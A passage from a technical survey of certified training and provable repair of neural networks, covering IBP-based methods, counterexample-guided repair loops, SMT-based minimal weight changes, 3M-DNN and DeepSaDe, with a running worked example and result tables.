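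*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) combines the two kinds of estimate inside one network. Its method, TAPS, splits the network in two. IBP computes a box containing every value the first part can output, and a gradient search then looks inside that box for the values on which the second part does worst. IBP overestimates the worst case and the search underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box. It combines SABR with TAPS because boxes grow with depth, so SABR alone tends to constrain the early layers too little or the late ones too much, while TAPS alone loosens the constraint only on the late ones.

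Mao and colleagues multiply the TAPS loss by an IBP loss, so that an example counts as solved when either is near zero. DL2 handles "or" in the same way. The IBP factor is essential. Without it, a network trained on MNIST withstood attacks on 94.5% of the images tested, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3, but a verifier proved it robust on only 17.5% of those tested and took an average of 817 seconds per image. Verification was so slow that they tested this network on only part of the test set. With the factor, the verifier proved robustness on 93.6% of images, at an average of 6.9 seconds each. Tao and Thakur later added a verifier to DL2, SABR and STAPS, and compared all three with their own method, PREPARED.

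### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

IBP's bounds are loose, but training with tighter ones usually lowers certified robustness. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound. IBP, the loosest, gave 86.8% certified robustness. CROWN, the tightest, gave 70.2%, and DeepZ, almost as tight, gave 69.8%.

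Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one method's bounds are strictly tighter than another's, the best network for the tighter method is at least as certifiable as the best network for the looser one. But gradient descent fails to find the tighter method's best network, which they attribute to the loss, because it can be discontinuous and very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

The running example sits exactly on such a discontinuity. When a ReLU's input z can be negative or positive, CROWN bounds the output between two straight lines. The lower line is 0 if z's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and z otherwise. The second neuron's range is [−0.5, 0.5], a tie, so CROWN uses 0, and the lower limit on the network's output is the minimum of −x + 0, which is −1.5. If the second bias rises from −1 to −0.999, the range extends further above zero than below it. The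 lower line becomes x − 0.999, and the limit becomes −x + x − 0.999 = −0.999. Raising the bias by a thousandth improves the bound by about half a unit. But at a bias of −1 or just below, the lower limit does not depend on the bias, so its gradient with respect to the bias is zero and does not direct a gradient step towards the better value. The bounds from IBP and DeepZ have no such jumps, and Jovanović and colleagues attribute DeepZ's poor result to sensitivity.

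### Certified training in 2026

The best current methods still rely on IBP and combine it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP adds the two losses, with weights α and 1 − α. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the adversarial loss with one that trains a student network to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as an adversarially trained teacher gives on the clean one. An IBP term keeps the student verifiable.

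Their comparison takes the figures for older methods from CTBench, a benchmark that retuned them. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust:

| Method | CIFAR-10, pixels ±2/255 | CIFAR-10, pixels ±8/255 | TinyImageNet, pixels ±1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
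| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| TAPS or STAPS | 77.1% / 64.2% | 50.0% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 22.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

There has been real progress for small perturbations, but in the middle column years of work have added only about half a percentage point of certified accuracy. SortNet, a special architecture, reaches 40.4% in that column but does worse than the newer methods at the smaller radii.

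Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, doubt that single rows like these compare methods fairly, because every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They tuned four methods automatically and compared the whole range of trade-offs. At ±8/255, all four, including plain IBP, achieved some of the best trade-offs, and they conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. At the smaller radii, SABR was generally best for ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test set had inflated earlier results.

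None of these methods gives a guarantee during training. SABR, STAPS, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT minimise a loss that is not guaranteed to bound the worst-case loss. Plain IBP does minimise a bound, but a low average over the training set does not mean that the bound is low enough for each region. A verifier provides the proof after training, and only for the inputs on which someone has run it. A certified accuracy of 65% therefore proves nothing about a new photograph, which needs its own verification run. But the rule in the running example, like an ACAS Xu property, covers one fixed input region, so a single successful run proves that the network satisfies it.

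Certified training makes that run much more likely to succeed. Melis and colleagues' teacher for CIFAR-10 at ±2/255 was 88.7% accurate and withstood a strong set of attacks on 72.4% of the images, but a verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. The student was nine points less accurate, but the verifier proved it robust on 65.1% of the test images. Verification still takes a lot of computation. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,585 hours verifying their SABR networks for this benchmark with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. With a limit of 100 seconds, verification took 227 hours and gave the same ranking of trade-offs, so they prefer networks that take little computation to verify over ever longer time limits.

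### The counterexample-guided loop

When a complete verifier rejects a network, it returns a counterexample, which can guide the next repair. The counterexample-guided loop keeps a list of the counterexamples found so far and repeats three steps:

1. Find the parameters with the lowest cost that satisfy the property at every input on the list. The cost may be the training loss or the size of the change.
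2. Run the verifier on the whole region P. If it proves the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, add the new counterexample to the list and return to step 1.

DL2's training alternates in a similar way, but it does not keep the old violations as constraints.

Suppose the list for the running example starts with x = 1 and the loop may change only the second neuron's weight. The smallest sufficient change is the one already seen, from 1 to 1.2, which leaves a violation at the new bend, x = 5/6. The output there is −5/6, or about −0.833, so the loop needs another round. Continuing with the worst violation each time gives:

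| Repairs so far | Second weight | Worst input | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8333 | −0.8333 |
| 2 | 1.24 | 0.8065 | −0.8065 |
| 3 | 1.248 | 0.8013 | −0.8013 |
| 4 | 1.2496 | 0.8003 | −0.8003 |

A weight of 1.25 would satisfy the property. Each repair covers four fifths of the remaining distance to that weight, so in exact arithmetic the loop never reaches 1.25, even though the verifier always returns the worst violation.

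The outcome depends on which parameters may change. If all the hidden layer's weights and biases are free, once x = 1 and x = 5/6 are on the list, the loop can choose either of the two minimal repairs (a first weight of 0.8 or a second bias of −0.8), and the next verification run ends the loop. But it can also lower the first bias to −0.2, an equally small change that fixes both listed inputs but creates a new violation at x = 0.5, which the loop must then repair.

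### When the loop stops

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse the loop as a method of robust optimisation, the field that deals with constraints that must hold for every value in an infinite set. They allow any cost J(θ), not only the size of the change, and write the property as

s(N(x; θ)) ≥ 0 for every x in P,

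where s is a function that is non-negative exactly when the output is allowed. For the running example, s(y) could be the smaller of y + 0.8 and −0.4 − y. Step 1 of the loop solves the repair problem with a finite list in place of P.

If the loop stops, the network satisfies the property, as long as the verifier is sound. Boetius and colleagues prove that it is also optimal. The final network has the lowest cost among all those that satisfy the property on the list. Every network that satisfies it on the whole of P is among these, so none of them can have a lower cost. (If step 1 finds only a local minimum, the result is only a local minimum too.)

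Whether the loop stops is a separate question, and the answer depends on the model, the input set and the verifier:

- **Linear models.** The loop always stops if the output is linear in x, P is a polytope and the verifier returns the worst violation. The worst violation of a linear constraint is at a vertex, and a polytope has finitely many. A similar argument covers single ReLU or sigmoid neurons on a box.
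- **Unbounded inputs.** The loop can run forever. In one of their examples, ReLU(−θ) + ReLU(θ − x) must be at least 1 for every real x, and the cost is ReLU(−θ). The best solution is θ = −1. But the loop starts at some θ ≥ 0, where the cost is zero, and the verifier returns an x at or above θ. The cheapest way to fix that x is to raise θ to at least x + 1, so θ moves further from the solution in every round.
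- **Early-exit verifiers.** These stop at the first counterexample they find, as most verifiers do. The loop can then fail even for a linear model. Suppose θ − x must be non-negative for every x in [0, 1] and the cost is |θ|, so the answer is θ = 1. If the verifier returns 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2, θ follows these values and never passes 1/2.

Boetius and colleagues left the question open for ReLU networks with bounded inputs, the usual case in repair. The vertex argument no longer applies to these networks because the worst input can lie anywhere inside P and moves when the parameters change. The endless run in the table above does not answer their question, because they consider networks in which all parameters may change together.

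A safety margin helps the loop end in practice. Boetius and colleagues' repair step requires s to be at least 0.0001, instead of 0, at the listed inputs. With that margin, the run in the table would end after five repairs, at a weight slightly above 1.25. More generally, a margin ensures that the loop ends if the parameters stay within fixed limits and step 1 always succeeds. There is then a limit on how fast the network's output can change with x, so each new counterexample must lie at least some minimum distance from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such points. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, though, that number can be far too large to be useful.

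### The loop in practice

Boetius and colleagues tested the loop on 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property φ2, on an MNIST network that had to be robust around 25 images at a time, and on some smaller networks. For step 1 they used SpecRepair, which retrains the network with a penalty on the listed violations. They limited each ACAS Xu or MNIST repair to three hours.

The early-exit verifier did better than the optimal one, although it looks worse in theory. Finding the worst violation often saved a few rounds, but usually took longer than the extra rounds would have. With the early-exit verifier, the loop repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks. With the optimal verifier, it repaired 28 and ran out of time on the other six. Some repairs of the smaller networks failed because step 1 could not remove all the listed violations. No run showed signs of looping endlessly. Goldberger and colleagues'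 version of the loop, which used an SMT solver in step 1, failed on ACAS Xu.

They also tried falsifiers, programs that look for counterexamples quickly but cannot prove that none exist. The loop runs the falsifier until it finds no more counterexamples, then calls the verifier. On MNIST, a falsifier based on projected gradient descent was about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier and gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases. On the ACAS Xu networks, the same falsifier generally found no counterexamples, although all 34 networks had some. Another falsifier, SpecAttack, worked on these networks, but it sometimes led to more rounds or slowed the final verification.

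The repaired ACAS Xu networks mostly kept their old behaviour. The median network repaired with the early-exit verifier gave the same advisory as the original on 99.5% of a grid of more than 24 million inputs. One network repaired with SpecAttack agreed with the original on only 14.5% of the grid, although its scores changed by just 0.16 on average. It still satisfies φ2, which is all the loop guarantees.

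For linear models the loop is unnecessary. Since the worst violation is always at a vertex, Boetius and colleagues put all the vertices on the list at the start and solved the repair as a single quadratic program. They tested this on small regression models that predict where a key is stored in a database. After repair, 72% of the models satisfied the stricter of two specifications, against 58% with SpecRepair and 30% with an older loop called Ouroboros. The quadratic program also shows when no repair exists, as it must have for the remaining 28%. The loop cannot show this for a neural network. If it reaches its time limit, the network may be correct only at the listed inputs, and the engineer cannot tell whether one more round would have repaired it or whether no repair exists.

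## Minimal repair as an SMT query

Step 1 of the counterexample-guided loop has to correct the network's outputs on a finite list of inputs, preferably with the smallest change to the weights. Retraining can do this, but it doesn't prove that the change is the smallest or, when it fails, that no repair exists. Goldberger and colleagues get both proofs from an ordinary verifier by fixing the inputs and treating the weights as the unknowns.

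### Weights as inputs

A verifier normally takes fixed weights and searches for an input. Goldberger and colleagues fix the input and search for new weights in one layer. In the running example, suppose the hidden layer may change and the input is x = 1. Let w₁ and w₂ be the changes to the two weights, and b₁ and b₂ the changes to the two biases. Then

f(1) = −ReLU(1 + w₁ + b₁) + ReLU(w₂ + b₂).

This is a small ReLU network with four inputs (the changes), two hidden neurons and known coefficients. The repair question is now a standard query for Marabou, the verifier they used: are there values of w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂, all between −δ and δ, for which the output lies in [−0.8, −0.4]? Such values, which would be a counterexample in verification, are the repair here. If Marabou proves that none exist, no change of ℓ∞ size δ or less to this layer corrects the output for this input.

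Binary search then finds the smallest δ. It starts from 0.2, which is enough because lowering the first weight to 0.8 works. The search tries 0.1 (yes), 0.05 (yes), 0.025 (no), 0.0375 (no) and so on, and ten queries narrow the answer to within 0.0002. It converges to 0.05, because four changes of size δ can raise f(1) to at most −1 + 4δ. With a sound and complete verifier, the method is also sound and complete for this layer and these inputs, and the repair it finds is minimal up to the search tolerance.

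Every further input adds a copy of the network, because the same weight changes have a different effect on each input. For 0.5 and 1.5 the copies are

f(0.5) = −ReLU(0.5 + 0.5w₁ + b₁) + ReLU(−0.5 + 0.5w₂ + b₂)

f(1.5) = −ReLU(1.5 + 1.5w₁ + b₁) + ReLU(0.5 + 1.5w₂ + b₂).

The copies share the four unknowns, but each has its own neurons, so three inputs and two neurons give six ReLUs and up to 2⁶ = 64 cases. The smallest δ is still 0.05, and only the change w₁ = b₁ = −0.05 and w₂ = b₂ = 0.05 achieves it. The outputs at the three inputs become −0.425, −0.8 and −0.75, which are all allowed.

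The property still fails on the interval. The change moves the bend from x = 1 to about 0.905, where the output is about −0.81. Every x between about 0.895 and 1 violates the lower limit. The loop would have to add one of these inputs and solve a larger query. Repairing the whole interval requires δ = 1/19, or about 0.053.

Layers before the edited one add nothing to the query, because the input and their weights are fixed, so their values are known. The query therefore has fewer ReLUs when the edited layer is closer to the output. For an ACAS Xu network (six hidden layers of 50 neurons), correcting ten inputs gives a query with 3,000 ReLUs if the first hidden layer may change, 500 if the last hidden layer may change, and none if only the output layer may change.

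### Why only one layer may change

Suppose the first output weight may also change, by v. The first neuron's contribution to f(1) becomes

(−1 + v) · ReLU(1 + w₁ + b₁),

and when the neuron is active, this contains the products v·w₁ and v·b₁. Marabou expects linear constraints and ReLUs, so it cannot handle these terms. Each additional editable layer can add another factor to the products.

A better encoding is unlikely to remove them. Wurm shows that no polynomial-size mixed-integer linear program can decide whether some choice of uncertain parameters produces a given kind of output, unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal. The proof fixes the network's input at 1, so the result also covers point repair for a single input when two layers may change. The proof relies on some weights appearing in two places, as they do in a convolutional layer. Wurm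 leaves the question open for networks where each weight appears only once and has its own limits.

### What NP-hardness implies

Single-layer point repair is in NP because it can be reduced to verification. Sotoudeh and Thakur state that it is also NP-hard, which requires a reduction from verification to repair. A simple reduction takes any network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1 and adds a new layer in front of it, with a single input fixed at 1 and every weight equal to 0.5. If these weights may change by up to 0.5, the new layer can produce every point in the original input box. A repair then exists exactly when the original network can produce the desired output on some input, and deciding whether it can is the NP-complete verification problem.

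Verification is hard even for networks with a single layer, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) adds that practical networks easily meet the conditions that make it hard.

NP-hardness means that no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, unless P = NP, but a particular instance can still be easy. In the query with six ReLUs, if δ is below 0.2, simple bounds show that the first neuron is active at all three inputs and that the second is inactive at 0.5 and active at 1.5. Only the second neuron at x = 1 is undecided, so the solver has two cases to check instead of 64. NP-hardness also doesn't rule out fast methods for a restricted class of changes, such as changes to the output layer.

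The "for all" in region repair may prevent any loop from solving every instance in polynomially many rounds. Wurm proves a similar result for deciding whether a network has a backdoor trigger, a pattern that forces one classification on every input. If the trigger's values come from a finite set, no complete method can decide this with polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists doubt. The same argument would apply to repair with parameters on a finite grid if Wurm's conjecture about the complexity of repair is right. Even then, a loop could finish quickly on many instances.

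### The output layer

If only the output layer may change, the hidden values at each listed input are known and no ReLU follows the unknown weights, so there are no cases to split. In the running example, the two hidden neurons output (0.5, 0) at x = 0.5, (1, 0) at x = 1 and (1.5, 0.5) at x = 1.5. Let the output weights be −1 + p and 1 + q. The smallest ℓ∞ change is the solution of this linear program:

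- minimise M, where −M ≤ p ≤ M and −M ≤ q ≤ M
- −0.8 ≤ 0.5(−1 + p) ≤ −0.4
- −0.8 ≤ −1 + p ≤ −0.4
- −0.8 ≤ 1.5(−1 + p) + 0.5(1 + q) ≤ −0.4

The condition at x = 0.5 requires p ≤ 0.2, and the condition at x = 1 requires p ≥ 0.2. The first output weight therefore changes from −1 to −0.8, and the second can stay at 1. This repairs the whole interval because changing the output layer cannot move the bend at x = 1, so the output is still linear between the three listed inputs and stays between allowed values. Sotoudeh and Thakur later found a way to change the weights of any layer without moving the bends.

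Repairing only the output layer requires an ℓ∞ change almost four times as large as repairing the hidden layer, and it makes some repairs impossible. For negative x, both hidden neurons output 0, so changing the output weights cannot affect f(x), but changing a hidden bias could.

Goldberger and colleagues write that the ℓ1 norm rules out a linear program even for the output layer, because it contains absolute values, and they used Marabou for it instead. This is too pessimistic. The standard technique, which Sotoudeh and Thakur mention, is to add one auxiliary variable per weight:

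- minimise t₁ + t₂
- t₁ ≥ p and t₁ ≥ −p
- t₂ ≥ q and t₂ ≥ −q

Each t is at least as large as the absolute value it stands for, and minimising lowers it until the two are equal. The result is an ordinary linear program, which gives p = 0.2 and q = 0 in the running example. The technique works because the program minimises the absolute values. A constraint requiring the change to be at least a certain size would not be linear.

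Requirements with an "or" need case splits. For example, "the label is anything except 7" means that at least one of the nine other scores is higher than the score for 7. "The label is 7" needs no split, because the score for 7 must exceed all nine others, which is nine linear inequalities that must hold together. For one input with an "or" requirement, it is easy to solve nine linear programs and keep the best solution. Five such inputs give 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, although a good solver can skip most of them. An ACAS Xu rule that allows two advisories has the same structure, with two alternatives per input.

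### The ACAS Xu run that did not finish

Goldberger and colleagues tried to repair an ACAS Xu network that broke a rule requiring it to advise a weak turn or no turn. The loop started from one known counterexample and, in each round, made the smallest possible ℓ1 change to the output layer alone. The first two modifications each changed one of the layer's 250 weights, and the third changed two, none by much more than 0.003. They stopped the run when the verifier had not finished checking the third modified network after several days.

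The bottleneck was therefore verifying the whole region, not searching for new weights. The same is true of any method that relies on a complete verifier for its guarantee. The counterexamples were also far apart, which Goldberger and colleagues suggest may explain why the violation was hard to remove.

Each round of the loop verifies a network that differs very little from the previous one, so starting the proof from scratch is wasteful. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, a solver that reuses the old proof. A proof that a property holds is a tree of cases, each ending in a contradiction, and DeepInc checks whether the same contradictions still arise with the new weights. The team tested it on five ACAS Xu networks after randomly changing weights by up to 5%. When all weights changed, 86% to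 89% of the old contradictions still arose. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of the tests and took half as long in total.

None of the random changes in these tests altered whether a property held, whereas the last round of a successful repair turns a violated property into a satisfied one. The old run therefore found a counterexample, so there may be no complete proof to reuse.

Yang and colleagues also built their solver into a repair method that uses gradient descent. To protect the network's other properties, the method limits each weight's change to a percentage of the weight's value. On five networks that violated φ2, it preserved more of 13 other properties than three existing methods did, especially robustness around particular inputs. With the tightest limit, however, φ2 itself was hard to fix.

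### How a minimal change does damage

The other experiment of Goldberger and colleagues was about watermarks, which are secret images that an owner trains a network to label in an odd way, so that the owner can later recognise a stolen copy. The question was how small a change would remove them. They used an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 150 neurons, 100 watermarks and an accuracy of 97%, and they changed only the output layer. For each watermark, they found the smallest change that gave it a different label. They also removed several at once:

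| Watermarks removed | Norm minimised | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ℓ∞ | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| 1 | ℓ1 | 94% | 56% | 97% |
| 5 | ℓ∞ | 59% | 47% | 80% |
| 5 | ℓ1 | 86% | 51% | 97% |
| 100 | ℓ∞ | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Changing the network's label for one image reduced its accuracy by ten percentage points, even though the ℓ∞ change to the network was provably minimal. Removing all 100 watermarks reduced accuracy below that of random guessing.

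To replace label A by label B, the solver must close the gap between their scores. A ReLU's output is never negative, so the change with the smallest maximum lowers every weight into A's output and raises every weight into B's output by the same amount, which averaged only 0.34. But the hidden values are non-negative for every other image too, so this change favours B over A on all of them, which explains the ℓ∞ result. The norm also allows needless changes, because once the largest change is 0.34, any other weight may move by up to 0.34 without increasing the ℓ∞ size, provided the requirement still holds. In the example Goldberger and colleagues illustrate, almost all 1,500 output weights changed. In the running example, the second output weight can likewise be anything from 0.8 to 1.2 without affecting M.

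With the ℓ1 norm, the smallest change alters one weight of the hidden neuron with the largest output on the watermark. In the illustrated case, this weight changed by about 35. The change hardly affects images that barely activate the neuron, which explains the better average. If many images depend on that neuron, accuracy can fall sharply, as in the case that ended at 56%.

A repair can affect inputs that nobody listed. One ℓ1 change that targeted five of the 100 watermarks removed 80 of them, with no significant drop in accuracy. Watermarks are unusual inputs that the network has been trained to label wrongly, so a natural mistake near the boundary between two labels may need a smaller weight change to fix. Still, the study is clear evidence that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect on behaviour.

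A minimal repair also tends to end on the boundary of what is allowed. In a worked example from Goldberger and colleagues, the linear program makes the two scores equal, so the label depends on how the network resolves ties. In the running example, f(1) is exactly −0.8, so a rounding error could bring the violation back. Requiring a small margin avoids both problems.

### 3M-DNN: splitting the network

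If several layers may change, the smallest repair can only shrink or stay the same. To avoid products of unknowns, Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, cut the network into pieces at chosen "separation layers". Their tool, 3M-DNN, does the following until it runs out of time:

1. It proposes new values for the separation layers on each listed input.
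2. For each piece, it finds the smallest single-layer change that turns the piece's known input values into its required output values, using the method of Goldberger and colleagues.
3. It combines the changes and keeps the result if it is smaller than the best one so far.

Because step 1 fixes the values between the pieces, each piece is a separate query and no two unknown weights multiply.

The example network has five layers and must prefer the second of two labels by a margin of 0.1 when the input is 1. The smallest change to a single layer has an ℓ1 size of 2.21, but 3M-DNN finds a change of size 2.11 by changing two layers. A neuron in the separation layer has the value 0.01, which the next layer multiplies by 1,000. 3M-DNN sets this value to 0 by changing one weight from 0.01 to 0, and one output weight then has to change by 2.1.

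An even smaller repair exists for the same two layers. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05, instead of lowering it to 0, makes the next neuron's value 50. An output weight attached to that neuron then needs to change by only 2.042, for a total change of 2.082. 3M-DNN would find this repair only if it proposed the value 0.05. Each single-layer query has a provably minimal answer for the proposed values, but the method can't try all of the infinitely many possible proposals, so it is neither complete nor guaranteed to find the global minimum. It remains sound for the listed inputs.

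Refaeli and Katz restrict the proposals to a grid and compare three ways of searching it: random search, greedy search, which always moves to the neighbouring point that requires the smallest change to the network, and Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores less promising directions. They tested these on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 20 neurons, allowing 1,000 seconds per repair. To correct one input, random search needed an average ℓ∞ change of 0.152 and left the network 69% accurate. Greedy search needed 0.013 and left it 94% accurate, and tree search did about as well.

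They then compared greedy two-layer repair with repair of the output layer alone, on 2,000 queries of each kind:

| Inputs corrected | Layers changed | Average ℓ∞ change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Output layer | 0.0307 | 93.94% |
| 1 | Two layers | 0.0305 | 93.97% |
| 2 | Output layer | 0.0464 | 91.63% |
| 2 | Two layers | 0.0459 | 91.78% |

The average change in two-layer repairs is only about 1% smaller than in output-layer repairs, and accuracy is at most 0.15 points higher, although Refaeli and Katz call the two-layer results superior. Repairing the output layer usually took less than a minute, and the two-layer search took longer. They also ran one three-layer repair as a demonstration, which in an hour found a change of 0.251, about eight times the two-layer average. The repaired network was 88.6% accurate. Three-layer repairs include all two-layer ones, so the true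 minimum cannot be larger than the best two-layer repair for the same input, but the search did not get close to it. On this evidence, editing more layers brings little benefit unless the search improves greatly.

### Asking about all inputs at once

Cohen and Stricman ask Z3, a general SMT solver, whether there exist weights that make the network correct for all inputs in the region, rather than for a list of inputs. An answer covers the entire region, so no loop is needed. But the formula contains products of weights and inputs, and Z3's exact algorithm for such formulas takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

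Their networks therefore had two inputs and only 22 or 162 parameters. In most trials they let one or two weights change, with a limit of 600 seconds. The repaired network had to give the correct label within an ℓ1 distance of 5 from a given point. To preserve its other behaviour, they also required it to classify a minimum number of training points correctly.

For one property of a 22-parameter network, Z3 found that changing a single weight could repair the network for 9 of the 22 weights, and proved that it could not for the other 13. The best of these repairs reduced the network's accuracy from 99.5% to 86.9%. When two weights could change, the best repair left the network 99.3% accurate. At the least demanding setting, Z3 found repairs for 156 of the 231 pairs of weights, proved that no repair existed for 61, and ran out of time on 14.

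A simple loop of retraining and verification reached 97.3% on the same problem in a few tens of seconds at most, while the trials with pairs of weights took hours. The comparison also gives Z3 an advantage, because it uses the best of many Z3 trials but only a single run of the loop, which Cohen and Stricman say could probably be tuned further.

### Avoiding the case splits

Other solver-based methods reduce the search by asking an easier question. *NNrepair* (2021) uses activation patterns that are typical of a label. If a neuron is active on a misclassified input but inactive in the pattern for the correct label, the method changes a weight to switch it off. In one example, the condition on the weight change δ is

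2(−1.5 + 4) + (−1.5 + δ)(0.75 + 2) ≤ 0,

which holds for every δ up to about −0.32, and the solver chose −0.4. Similar constraints keep the pattern intact on inputs that the network already classifies correctly. The later layers do not appear in the query at all, so the repair works only as well as the pattern predicts the label. The result is an "expert" network for one class.

*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) keeps the split into cases by ReLU state but gives it to a mixed-integer solver, which uses a binary variable for the state of each ReLU. It also minimises loss on the original task instead of the size of the weight change, so it more directly targets the kind of damage seen in the watermark study.

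Recent solver-based repair of transformers has moved further from SMT. *RepTran* (2026) describes PRoViT, a provable method for vision transformers that changes only the final layer to keep the problem manageable. *WARP* (2026) edits a layer before the final one in language classifiers. It approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, solves a quadratic program, and repeats both steps with the updated weights. The program's constraints correct the listed mistakes and preserve the predictions on a second list of inputs. The guarantee comes from the repaired network's margins and applies to individual samples. *WARP* is therefore a point repair, like that of Goldberger and colleagues, but it does not search through ReLU cases.

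## DeepSaDe: an SMT solver inside training

The solver-based methods so far start from a finished network. DeepSaDe (Deep Satisfiability Descent) uses the solver during training, so that every network it saves satisfies the property on the whole input region. The solver chooses only the weights of the last layer, where there are no ReLU cases to split. Gradient descent trains the other layers.

### SaDe and linear models

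*SaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2021) first applied the idea to linear models. It treats learning as a MaxSMT problem, in which a solution must satisfy every hard constraint and as many soft constraints as possible. The property is a hard constraint, and the soft constraints stand in for the training loss. For an example with label y, one soft constraint might require a prediction within 0.1 of y and another a prediction within 0.2, so a closer prediction satisfies more of them.

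The hard constraint contains a "for all", which the solver, Z3, replaces with an equivalent condition on the weights. For instance, "ax + b > 0 for every x in [0, 1]" becomes "b > 0 and a + b > 0".

With more than a few dozen training examples, this was far too slow. SaDe therefore solves a small problem for each batch of examples (five in the experiments) and searches only near the current weights. Each weight may move by at most a fixed amount α, and only in the direction of gradient descent. If the solver finds nothing within five seconds, SaDe reverses the direction and continues with the next batch.

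On three small tasks, SaDe took about 2, 6 and 30 times as long as regularised training, with no significant difference in accuracy. Training neural networks with SaDe was infeasible because each soft constraint would have contained the whole network.

### One training step

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, avoid this by giving the solver only the last layer. Before training, the solver finds last-layer weights that satisfy the property. DeepSaDe then does the following for each batch:

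1. It computes the gradient of the ordinary training loss, with no penalty for violations.
2. It uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to turn the box of allowed inputs into a box that contains every possible input h to the last layer.
3. It writes the property as a formula over that box: for every h in the box, if h meets the condition P, then the output Wh + b meets the requirement C. The unknowns are W and b. P usually concerns particular input features, such as a household's income, so extra connections copy those features unchanged to the last layer.
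4. It tries several points along the last layer's gradient step, from the longest move to the shortest, and takes the first that satisfies the formula. Checking given weights is faster than searching for new ones.
5. If none of them works, it solves a MaxSMT problem like SaDe's, with the formula as a hard constraint.
6. If it now has valid weights, it saves the network if it is the best so far on validation data. Only then does it take a gradient step on the earlier layers.
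7. If the solver finds no solution, it leaves the earlier layers alone and randomly flips the signs of the last layer's gradient for the next batch.

DeepSaDe has to save the network before it updates the earlier layers, because that update changes the box from step 2 and can make the last layer invalid.

This happens quickly in the running example. Let the output be a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c, where h₁ and h₂ are the two hidden neurons and c is an added output bias. For x in [0.5, 1.5], the formula is

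−0.8 ≤ a·h₁ + b·h₂ + c ≤ −0.4 for every h₁ in [0.5, 1.5] and h₂ in [0, 0.5].

Suppose the solver starts with a = b = 0 and c = −0.6. The only training example is x = 1 with label −1, the loss is the squared error, the learning rate is 0.2, α is 0.1, and step 4 tries four points.

- **First batch.** The full gradient step lowers a and c by 0.16 each, which would allow an output of −1 at h₁ = 1.5. Three quarters of the step would allow −0.9. Half of it allows −0.8, so DeepSaDe accepts a = −0.08 and c = −0.68.
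- **Second batch.** The gradient favours lowering a and c further, but any decrease breaks the lower limit. The solver finds only the current weights. The gradient step on the hidden layer then raises the first neuron's weight and bias by about 0.008 each, so h₁ can now reach about 1.52.
- **Third batch.** The current weights now allow an output of about −0.8015, and everything else in the search area is lower still. The solver reports that there is no solution.
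- **Fourth batch.** If the random flip reverses the sign for a but not for c, the full step gives a ≈ 0.02 and c ≈ −0.78, which satisfies the formula. The error at x = 1 rises slightly, but training can continue.

### What the guarantee covers

The property holds for every input in the box, whether or not it resembles the training data, and needs no separate verification. But by default the box covers only the range of each feature in the training data. If the highest income in the data is $200,000, the guarantee doesn't cover a household that earns $201,000 unless the engineer widens the box.

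The activation functions must be non-decreasing, as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are, because IBP applies them to the lower and upper limits. The last layer must be linear. Goyal and colleagues used fully connected networks and left convolutional networks for future work. The requirement C can be any formula the solver can handle, including one with "or". The condition P must be stated in terms of the network's inputs, which rules out "if there is a pedestrian ahead" for a network whose inputs are only pixels.

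DeepSaDe is sound but not complete. The output-layer repair from the previous section, a = −0.8 and b = 1 with no bias, satisfies the property on [0.5, 1.5]. But the formula rejects it, because the box includes h₁ = 0.5 with h₂ = 0.5, which no input produces. For this box, a suitable c exists only if |a| + 0.5|b| is at most 0.4. DeepSaDe is also a training method and is not designed to stay close to an existing network, so an engineer who used it for repair would get no guarantee of a minimal change.

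### Five tasks

Goyal and colleagues tested DeepSaDe on five tasks, each with a rule:

- **Expenses:** predict five kinds of household spending. The total must not exceed the household's income, and going out must not take more than 5% of it.
- **Loans:** refuse anyone who earns less than $5,000 and has no credit history.
- **Music:** classify songs into five genres. A Beatles song must be pop or rock.
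- **Digits:** name the digits in four MNIST images. The sum of the predicted labels must exceed 10.
- **Sushi:** predict how a person ranks four kinds of sushi. The answer must be a coherent ranking.

In the table, the baseline for expenses is a network with a penalty on violations, and the baseline for loans, music and sushi is semantic loss. The baseline for digits is an ordinary network, as Goyal and colleagues found no other method that could enforce the rule. DeepSaDe satisfied the rule on 100% of test examples in every task.

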